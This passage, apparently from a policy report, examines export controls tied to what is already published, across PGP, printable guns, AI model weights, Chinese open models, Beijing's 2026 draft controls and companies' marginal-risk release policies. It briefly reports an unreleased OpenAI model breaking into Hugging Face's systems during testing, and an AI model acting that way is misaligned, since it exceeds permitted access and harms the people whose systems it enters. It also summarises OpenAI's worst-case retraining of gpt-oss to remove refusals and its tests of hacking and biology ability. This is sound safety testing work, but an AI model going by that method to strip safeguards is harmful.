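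- someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format
- it is ready for insertion into a machine that can make the item.

The number of people who already have the file is irrelevant. Under a strict reading, someone could still publish the machine instructions in a printed book, as MIT Press did with PGP.

The states sued again. A judge kept the files under the State Department's control until an appeals court overturned his order in April 2021, and the transfer took effect on 26 May, according to the Federal Register (2021). The files had a new regulator but were still controlled. International Trade Insights advised exporters in *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) that the files no longer qualified for the exemption for publication.

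Section 734.7(c) has also remained in force under a government that wanted looser rules on guns. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) reversed the Biden administration's limits on firearm exports and restored the controls in place at the end of Donald Trump's first term. Section 734.7(c) dated from that term, so it stayed. The eCFR's amendment history shows no change to it between April 2024 and August 2026.

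None of this removed the files. Designers abroad have published better printable guns, including the FGC-9, which a man in Germany released in 2020 and rebels in Myanmar later used. The control is a weak barrier to determined users, but it allows the government to act against Americans who post such files openly. Under it, the Liberator's 100,000 downloads do not determine whether the files are controlled.

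### Why the two cases ended differently

| | PGP | Liberator |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction the publisher feared | Built-in government access to messages | Gun control |
| Control that officials applied | Export rules for munitions | Export rules for munitions |
| Businesses that wanted decontrol | Software companies, banks and online sellers | Almost none |
| Result | Much looser rules after nine years | A specific exception to the exemption for publication |

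Both releases made copies permanently available, so availability cannot explain the different results. The two cases differed most in who else wanted decontrol. Encryption controls were costing large companies sales, and the Defense Department wanted to buy the products those companies would make if the controls were lifted. Hardly any company earned money from exporting printable gun files. Gunmakers wanted to sell finished guns, and the 2020 rule helped them do so but kept the files under control.

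Printable guns were also much easier than encryption to separate from harmless products. Diffie and Landau point out that a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message, so any control strict enough to frustrate spies would also affect banks. The drafters of section 734.7(c) could describe a narrow class of files without affecting the rest of the gun trade.

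Publication did not change the law by itself in either case. Under the 2025 rule on model weights, a sufficiently advanced open release would have moved the threshold without a campaign, a lawsuit or a vote in Congress. Zimmermann and Wilson had no such rule to rely on, so in the earlier model their b, the benefit of release apart from decontrol, must have exceeded the penalty they expected. Their cases are evidence that committed people sometimes publish to defeat a law, but not that an availability test would lead more people to do so.

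### Model weights as a third case

Model weights cost far more to produce than either PGP or the Liberator. Zimmermann wrote PGP without funding and missed five mortgage payments while doing so. Defense Distributed made the Liberator on a second-hand printer that had cost about $8,000. At $2 per chip-hour, training the largest LLaMA cost about $2 million, and reaching the 2025 rule's limit with the same chips would have cost around $375 million. Newer chips lower that figure, but an individual activist still couldn't afford it.

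Far fewer people can build and publish an advanced model than could write an encryption program, which any competent programmer with the right textbooks could do. A government could not hope to watch all those programmers, but it can identify the companies that train the largest models. An employee with Zimmermann's convictions would have to leak the weights, at much greater personal risk. A company's managers would want a commercial reason to release a model, and they have lawyers who can work out how a release would affect the controls on their other products. Pre-emptive releases of large models are therefore likely to be rarer and more calculated than releases of encryption software were in the PGP era.

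Model weights resemble encryption software more than printable-gun files because they have so many uses. The same file can help a hospital write letters and a criminal write malware, so a control on it burdens many legitimate users, who will lobby against it. A narrow exception like section 734.7(c) would be hard to draft, because that section's condition that a file be ready for a machine to use would not exclude any trained weights.

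Encryption also reached a point at which further improvement hardly mattered. Once people could freely download a cipher that nobody could break, a longer key added little, and governments had to decide on decontrol only once. By contrast, a closed AI model may overtake an open one within months, with capabilities the open one lacks. A moving threshold would therefore repeatedly create occasions for pre-emptive release.

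## Foreign developers as the reference point: DeepSeek and Qwen

Chinese companies have published so many strong AI models since 2024 that, by 2026, an American rule tied to the best open model would in practice have been tied to a Chinese one. The two best-known developers, neither of which needs American permission to publish, are DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud-computing company that makes the Qwen models.

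### Releases from Qwen2.5 to Kimi K3

Alibaba published Qwen2.5 in September 2024, in seven sizes of up to 72 billion weights. Most came under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The largest came under Alibaba's own licence, which required services with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission.

DeepSeek-V3 followed on 26 December 2024, also under its developer's own licence. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, five days after the American rule on model weights appeared in the Federal Register. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to work through problems step by step before answering. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, and explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's output. R1's weights plainly count as published under section 734.7(a), while it is arguable whether the leaked LLaMA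 weights do.

Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by almost 1,000% since January. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025. Alibaba said that by then people had downloaded Qwen models more than 300 million times and made over 100,000 new models from them. Download counts are a rough measure of use, since one server can fetch the same file many times, but the number of derived models suggests that many developers build on Qwen.

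The models of 2026 are much larger. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), DeepSeek V4 was due to leave its preview stage in mid-July, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, on 19 July. That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights made it the largest open model in the world, according to People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Such models appeal partly because of their price. Tunguz calculated that the median leading open model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest, cost about 90% less.

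### DeepSeek-V3 and the limit of 10²⁶ operations

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one fragment of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides the network into many parts and sends each fragment to a few of them. The idle parts do no arithmetic, so the N in the formula from the January 2025 rule should be the number of active weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion fragments, which took

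6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 30 times fewer than the rule's limit of 10²⁶. To reach the limit with the same design, DeepSeek would have needed 450 trillion fragments of text. Even someone who wrongly counted all 671 billion weights would get only 6 × 10²⁵.

In its technical report, DeepSeek put V3's training at 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier experiments and salaries. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took more than eleven times as many operations to train, and DeepSeek reported that V3 beat it on most tests.

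V3 is therefore a real counterpart to Heron, the efficient open model in the earlier example. Because DeepSeek described its training method in detail, the release would have exempted no models under Note 2 but every weaker closed model under the preamble. The difference had no effect in January 2025, because the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that no closed model had yet passed the limit.

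The DeepSeek case shows that capability can spread without anyone crossing a compute limit. A regulator watching only for training runs of 10²⁶ operations would have had no reason to look at V3 or R1, although R1 could compete with leading American models.

### How far open models are behind

The effect of a rule that compares abilities depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. In October 2025, it found that the best open models were three months behind the best models overall. Its later analysis, covering the period since January 2026, put them four months behind closed models. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag for Chinese open models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

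The gap is wider in tests of cyberattack skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model at cyber tasks and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

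CAISI and the British institute also tested Kimi K3 together. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the study did not name. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated more loosely that open models in general lag behind the leading models by less than a year.

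| Evaluator | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months, about 7 index points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, 8 index points |
| CAISI and the UK institute, July 2026 | Kimi K3's cyber ability | 44 percentage points |
| UK institute, August 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

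These figures differ partly because developers do not improve every skill at the same rate, so an open model can be close behind on general tests and further behind at hacking.

A gap in months and a gap in points also measure different things. Epoch's gap of four months and eight points implies that the best closed models had been improving by about two points a month. If they began to improve twice as fast and open developers stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points. Kimi K3's score of less than half the American average could therefore be consistent with a lag of several months, if American models had recently made rapid progress in that field.

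The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each open model with the first closed model that scored at least as well. In mid-June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. It was still unknown how long open developers would take to reach that score, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't measure this. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

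If the preamble's test were in force, a closed model would stay under control for roughly as many months as open models lagged behind it. A company that launched the world's best model on 1 January could expect to need licences until about the beginning of May if officials used a general index with a four-month lag, or until mid-July or later if they used an index of cyber ability. The bureau chose a general aggregate, so its control would probably have lapsed while open models were still well behind in at least one dangerous skill.

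### What the companies wanted

Under the preamble's test, a foreign company could make closed American models exempt by publishing the weights of its own model. GLM-5.2 scored 51, so if the test used that index, every closed American model with a score of 50 or less would have become exempt when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. Any automatic comparison that counts foreign models would work the same way. Companies sometimes make such comparisons voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it used Chinese models as a baseline for one of its open releases.

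Such a test would give Z.ai the power to set the rules. It would affect incentives only if the prospect of looser American controls led some Chinese company to publish more, and the companies have given other reasons for publishing.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead in a fast-moving field. He thought that a company's lasting advantage was its people and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He also thought DeepSeek lost little by releasing its models openly and gained respect for doing so. On this account, recruitment and reputation are enough to explain an open release. Liang was speaking six months before the American rule appeared.

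In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) suggests several further benefits of releasing open models. People who use Qwen may buy more of Alibaba's cloud services. Start-ups saw how much attention DeepSeek received and wanted the same from investors and potential employees. Cheap open models also undercut American companies' high prices, which the Chinese government may welcome while the United States restricts China's access to chips. These are an analyst's inferences rather than statements by the companies, but all are ordinary commercial or political reasons.

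Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Other organisations could then run K3 on their own machines, which would spread the model further than Moonshot could by itself.

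American export controls may therefore have encouraged open release by making chips scarce, which is a different mechanism from the one in the incentive argument. Webster points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve their users while also training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other people run the models on their own chips. A company that publishes for this reason would do so even if publication had no effect on what American companies may export.

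None of these accounts mentions American decontrol as a reason to publish. That omission is weak evidence by itself, because companies prefer to talk about flattering motives. But Chinese developers probably had nothing to gain from decontrol, which would mainly have helped their American competitors. DeepSeek also did not need to escape the control on its own weights, since V3 was far below the limit. By the time V4 and K3 came out, the American government had stopped enforcing the rule.

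DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot thus closely resemble the foreign developer in the earlier model. American officials could not reduce these companies' releases much by removing the availability test from the rules, but they could stop the releases from loosening controls on American companies.

### Beijing's proposal of October 2026

The Chinese government has some say over whether Chinese companies may publish their best models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension rather than an endorsement of open weights. He notes that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 and evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

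Three months later it proposed a way to decide. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries dated 16 October, would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three are in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries asked for comments by 15 November.

The draft would require a licence to export a large model that meets any one of three conditions, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which went through the annex item by item:

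- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure matches the limit in the American rule. Alone, it would have missed DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The second would have missed them too, since each has about a third of 2 trillion weights. But R1 would probably have been in the top ten when it came out, so the ranking condition covers the efficient models that a limit on operations misses. Kimi K3 would meet the second condition on size alone.

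The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). It would also ban exports of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

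A company could offer a restricted model abroad through an app, a website or a programming interface without a licence, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's machines. If it ran the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, it could get the licence automatically.

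The draft would not control technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, a publication test much like section 734.7(a). A new open release of a restricted model would need a licence, which the ministry says it would grant automatically and, in most cases, as soon as the company declared the export. The American rule of January 2025 required no licence to publish weights, so the Chinese draft is stricter on this point, though its licensing requirement is light for now.

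### Registration and the question of a rush

One part of the proposal already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they export anything on the draft list, and must judge for themselves whether their technology is on it. Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another large developer, had registered.

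The English version that Stan quotes says the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official approval. The Chinese text, Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), says only that they completed the registration formalities and then the open-source release and overseas licensing. Token Runner stresses that registration is not a licence. It also reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered for the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

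The exemption for technology that is already public gives companies a reason to publish early. Some companies had warning that restrictions might come. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry also says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft. Kimi K3 appeared in July, and DeepSeek V4 was due to leave preview that month.

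Nothing public shows that any company rushed a release to get ahead of the proposal. Moonshot was not among the companies Reuters named, and its shortage of computing capacity and search for users explain the timing of K3 well enough. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered after the draft came out rather than avoiding it. A company that expected an automatic licence would also have gained little by rushing.

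The ministries left companies little opportunity to rush out models after the announcement. Registration began the day they published the draft, and it covers exports that companies had begun but not finished. This was a sensible precaution, because announcing a restriction months before it takes effect encourages people to publish in the meantime. But companies can still act on rumours of the next restriction. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. A developer that believes this may prefer to publish its next model while licences are still automatic.

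### Beijing's influence over an American threshold

If the United States adopted another moving threshold and China adopted the October draft, Beijing would gain some control over what American companies may export. Suppose the best Chinese model, still unpublished, scores 80 on the benchmark that American officials use. The best open model from anywhere else scores 70, and three American companies have closed models that score 65, 73 and 78. The model at 65 is already exempt. The other two become exempt if Beijing licenses the Chinese model's release and stay controlled if it refuses.

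Beijing can influence only the margin between 70 and 80. That influence would disappear if an American or European developer published a model as good as the Chinese one, and Beijing cannot make an unwilling company publish by offering it a licence. It also has no obvious reason to use this power. Refusing a licence would keep some American models out of foreign markets, but it would also hold back a Chinese model that might have done well there. The effect on American exports would probably be a side effect of a decision Chinese officials made for other reasons.

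Chinese controls would also depend on foreign progress, because of the top-ten condition. Suppose a Chinese model with 1 trillion weights, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, ranks ninth in the world and therefore needs a licence. If American companies then release three better models, it falls to twelfth place and no longer meets any of the three conditions, so its developer can publish it without a licence. This applies even if the American models are closed, assuming that the public rankings include closed models, as most do. If the Chinese model is also the best open one, publishing it would raise the American threshold. Developers in each country would then be loosening the other country's controls without a decision by either government.

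The Chinese ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. This process is slower and more deliberate than the top-ten condition because officials have to decide that a technology is out of date.

### The American dispute over distillation

The strength of Chinese open models has led some Americans to ask whether the United States should restrict them. Much of the dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported in September that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

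Those who favour restrictions regard this distillation as the theft of American capabilities, which Chinese companies then give away. An unnamed official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one of several factors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

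Opponents of government action can point to companies' own defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes those that Anthropic introduced in October. The company stopped users from altering conversation history, which had helped them extract the model's written reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk extraction. It reported that these measures reduced the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90–99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The measures also cost it revenue and inconvenienced some legitimate users. Anthropic asked other American companies to follow, because distillers would otherwise move to less protected models. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested that such defences could make immediate government intervention less necessary.

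If distillation matters as much as the unnamed official believes, it would complicate a moving threshold. Chinese developers would get some of their models' ability from the answers American models give to customers, and publishing those models would then free older American ones from control. Successful defences against distillation would keep the threshold lower for longer. A closed developer might therefore have a small reason to tolerate some distillation, since the resulting open models could free its older products for export, but this is unlikely to persuade any developer because it would also help competitors.

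By mid-October 2026 the government had not banned Chinese open models. According to Zhou, it had also not added their developers to the Entity List over distillation, despite two months of speculation. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. The main export rule that followed, in November, concerned remote access to chips.

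Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's draft defence bill contains a similar ban for the Department of Defense and names ten developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The ban also covers models that others have fine-tuned or distilled from those developers' models. Neither proposal had become law by then. Zhou expects such bans might still discourage American companies that sell to the government from using Chinese models in their other products.

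American companies are also trying to provide alternatives. Reflection AI, a start-up in which NVIDIA has invested about $800 million, released its first open model, Beam, in early October. It has 501 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. If American open models became the best available, Beijing's licensing decisions would no longer affect a moving US threshold, but American publishers would gain the same influence over it.

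The restrictions under discussion would leave DeepSeek's weights on public websites. Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American goods, and a procurement ban would keep its models off government computers. Under a rule like the one from January 2025, a Chinese model that no federal agency was allowed to use would still count as published, and it could still determine which American models needed a licence.

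## Company release decisions measured against models already available

The moving threshold of January 2025 was never used to decide an export, but AI companies make a similar comparison when they choose whether to publish a model and how heavily to guard it. No law requires this comparison, in which they estimate how much danger the model would add to that posed by models already available. Each competitor's release can therefore change the estimate.

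### Three baselines for marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release, or what it adds to the risk from things already available, can be written as

marginal risk = R(B + m) − R(B)

where m is the new model, B is the baseline (everything people are assumed to have already) and R is the expected harm over some period, such as a year. The difficult part is choosing B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected harm from biological attacks is 100 units a year in a world without AI. It rises to 130 once people can download the best open model, and to 138 once they can also use every available closed model. A company now wants to publish a new open model that would raise the total to 140.

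| Baseline | Harm before release | Harm after release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| Best open model | 130 | 140 | 10 |
| Every model the public can use | 138 | 140 | 2 |

All three rows describe the same release, but only the last gives the harm it would actually add. The first attributes the effects of all earlier models to the new one, and the second omits from the baseline what attackers can already get from closed models.

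The last baseline is also the easiest to overstate. A closed model may be able to help an attacker a great deal, but its developer trains it to refuse, watches for misuse and bans accounts. If the company considering a release assumes that attackers can get past these safeguards, it might put existing harm at 140 instead of 138, and its own release will seem to add no harm.

Closed models can also disappear from the baseline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a company publishes weights because a closed model is already as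 dangerous, those weights will remain available after the closed model is withdrawn.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that marginal-risk results can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Two companies using different baselines can both report a small marginal risk and mean different things by it.

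### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated what a capable attacker could do with the larger model.

Developers had usually tested how often an open model refuses dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of what an attacker could do by retraining the model, so Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and several million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good answers, they first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals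 fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with access to a web browser, at biology. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

The comparison used three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also used a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that does not refuse requests. That version stood in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts.

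| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | Within the margin of error of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better | Worse |
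| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | 3–5 points better than R1-0528 | About level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, included only one of the three open models in its tests, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after it had finished. Their release changed the baseline while OpenAI was still measuring against it.

The retrained model was generally the strongest open model in biology, though it still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other three models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. In a fairer comparison, which used the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, at least one other open model scored at or near its level on most tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but did not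 significantly advance the frontier.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. Training gpt-oss on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, all the models failed every task unless they received hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

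The hacking results therefore don't show whether gpt-oss was better or worse at hacking than the best open model of the time, which was the second baseline. OpenAI was reassured because o3 itself was well below the level the company considers dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI also considered who might misuse the model and what safeguards were possible. The model was below the company's danger level and added little to what was already available, so we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do with a model that was plainly dangerous but no more so than one already on the internet.

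### What the companies' policies allow after a rival's release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for severe risks, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. This version of the no-AI baseline is fixed, so it doesn't change when other companies publish models.

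The safeguards are less fixed. OpenAI must normally have strong protections in place before it deploys a High model. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
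- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." The clause still drew criticism when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025).

The last condition protects less when the rival's safeguards are weaker. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90. If a rival releases a closed model at 70, OpenAI has to stay above 70. If the rival publishes weights from which anyone can strip the safeguards, its score is close to 0, and OpenAI could meet the condition with almost any safeguards. Only the first condition, which is a marginal-risk test, would then prevent a large reduction. With a dangerous open model already in circulation, OpenAI could argue that weaker safeguards on its own model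 add little risk.

Rivals' models can also affect an ordinary release. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that judgment.

The clause is still much weaker than the moving threshold in the export rule, because OpenAI's managers have to decide to use it and it changes only one company's safeguards. But outsiders can trigger both. A foreign developer or a thief could create the situation that allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards.

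Other developers' policies make the comparison at different points. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another company reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Some measures in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework were meant for the whole industry, and DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's framework of the same month made the comparison part of how it defined the danger level, which a model reached only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a model would not reach that level if another model already made the same catastrophe possible.

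In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 on how the company complies with Californian and European law, keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. But the document's lowest level for hacking covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources", with no date attached. If those resources include open models, that level covers more with every release. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks.

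In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that older framework too, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The company had also found that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and, by OpenAI's account, no longer suited the systems the company was building. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 version and confirmed that Astra was Critical.

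### Open and closed developers measuring against each other

Chinese developers have begun to write similar policies for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out one that the safety organisation Concordia AI developed with Z.ai. It compares a new open model with existing tools and closed models. A model better than the best closed ones should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One well below them needs only simplified testing and self-governance by the community and industry.

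Here, progress in closed models relaxes the precautions for open ones, which is the reverse of the January 2025 rule, where progress in open models relaxed the control on closed ones. An open model that matches the closed frontier today would need standard testing. If closed models improve quickly and its developer waits a year to release it, the same model may be far enough behind to qualify for light treatment, although it is just as dangerous as before.

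If closed developers also measured themselves against open models, each side could use the other's releases to justify its own. Tse and colleagues' framework partly guards against this by suspending any release that crosses certain absolute limits and by having developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Tse and colleagues also describe a release that was more cautious than a simple comparison might suggest, in which Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened online access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

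### Twenty releases of 3% each

Small increases can add up even if every company measures honestly. Suppose the risk starts at 100 and each release adds 3% to the risk left by the one before. After n releases the total is

100 × 1.03ⁿ

| Releases | Total risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 3% |
| 5 | 116 | 3% |
| 10 | 134 | 3% |
| 20 | 181 | 3% |

After twenty releases the risk is about 81% higher, although each company's increase looked small. The result doesn't depend much on compounding, since adding three units per release instead of 3% would still raise the total from 100 to 160.

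A company that rejects any model adding more than 5% to existing risk would approve all twenty, because it measures each one against the risk level at the time. A company that refuses to let the total pass 150 would approve thirteen and reject the fourteenth, which would take the total from about 147 to 151. The fourteenth model adds proportionally no more risk than the others, but it exceeds the fixed limit because the earlier increases still count.

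The moving version also rewards a developer for releasing its progress in small steps. A model that adds 20% fails the 5% test. If the developer publishes it as four successive versions, each adding about 4.7%, all four pass and the public ends up with the same model. Companies already release improved versions every few months for commercial reasons, so a developer might benefit from this without planning to.

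Small steps are also hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error of several percentage points on some of their tests. A series of real improvements could each fall within the margin of error of the last, although test scores are not measures of risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers of open models consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that successive releases don't gradually reach High or Critical levels without any clear jump. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about increases that seem acceptable one at a time.

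If open models keep improving, one of them will eventually exceed any threshold based on a 2021 baseline. A rule that keeps that baseline will then restrict every later model of similar ability, including those that give attackers nothing new. This is the burden argument for availability tests applied to a company's own policy, and it probably explains why OpenAI combined a fixed definition of danger with safeguards that can be adjusted.

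### When a release adds nothing

Defenders of the marginal risk test can reply that releasing a model harms nobody if it gives attackers nothing new. The accumulation example does not refute this, because its large total comes from twenty releases that each add 3%. Releases that add nothing do not accumulate into a larger risk, so blocking them would be futile.

The reply holds only if the increase is zero or very close to it, and equal test scores do not guarantee that. Two models may do equally well in biology, but if one needs a rack of expensive chips and the other runs on a laptop, many more people can use the second. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with the same scores may differ in how easy they are to run or retrain and in how often they make things up. The existing model also has to be available to the same people. A closed model that only vetted laboratories can use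 does not meet this condition if anyone can download the new one.

A company's estimate of the risk its release adds also depends on whether it counts models that others have not yet published. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and publishing either one would raise the risk from 130 to 140, after which publishing the other would add nothing. Each company expects the other to publish, concludes that its own release makes no difference, and goes ahead. Each calculation is correct if the other company does publish, but neither includes the 10-unit increase that they would have avoided if both had held back.

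So the reply is much stronger for a release that copies something already public than for one that anticipates a competitor's release. OpenAI's clause reflects this difference by requiring confirmation that the other release has occurred. Companies that ignore the difference risk a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the developer most inclined to publish gives the others an excuse to do the same.

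### Whether companies have acted on a rival's release

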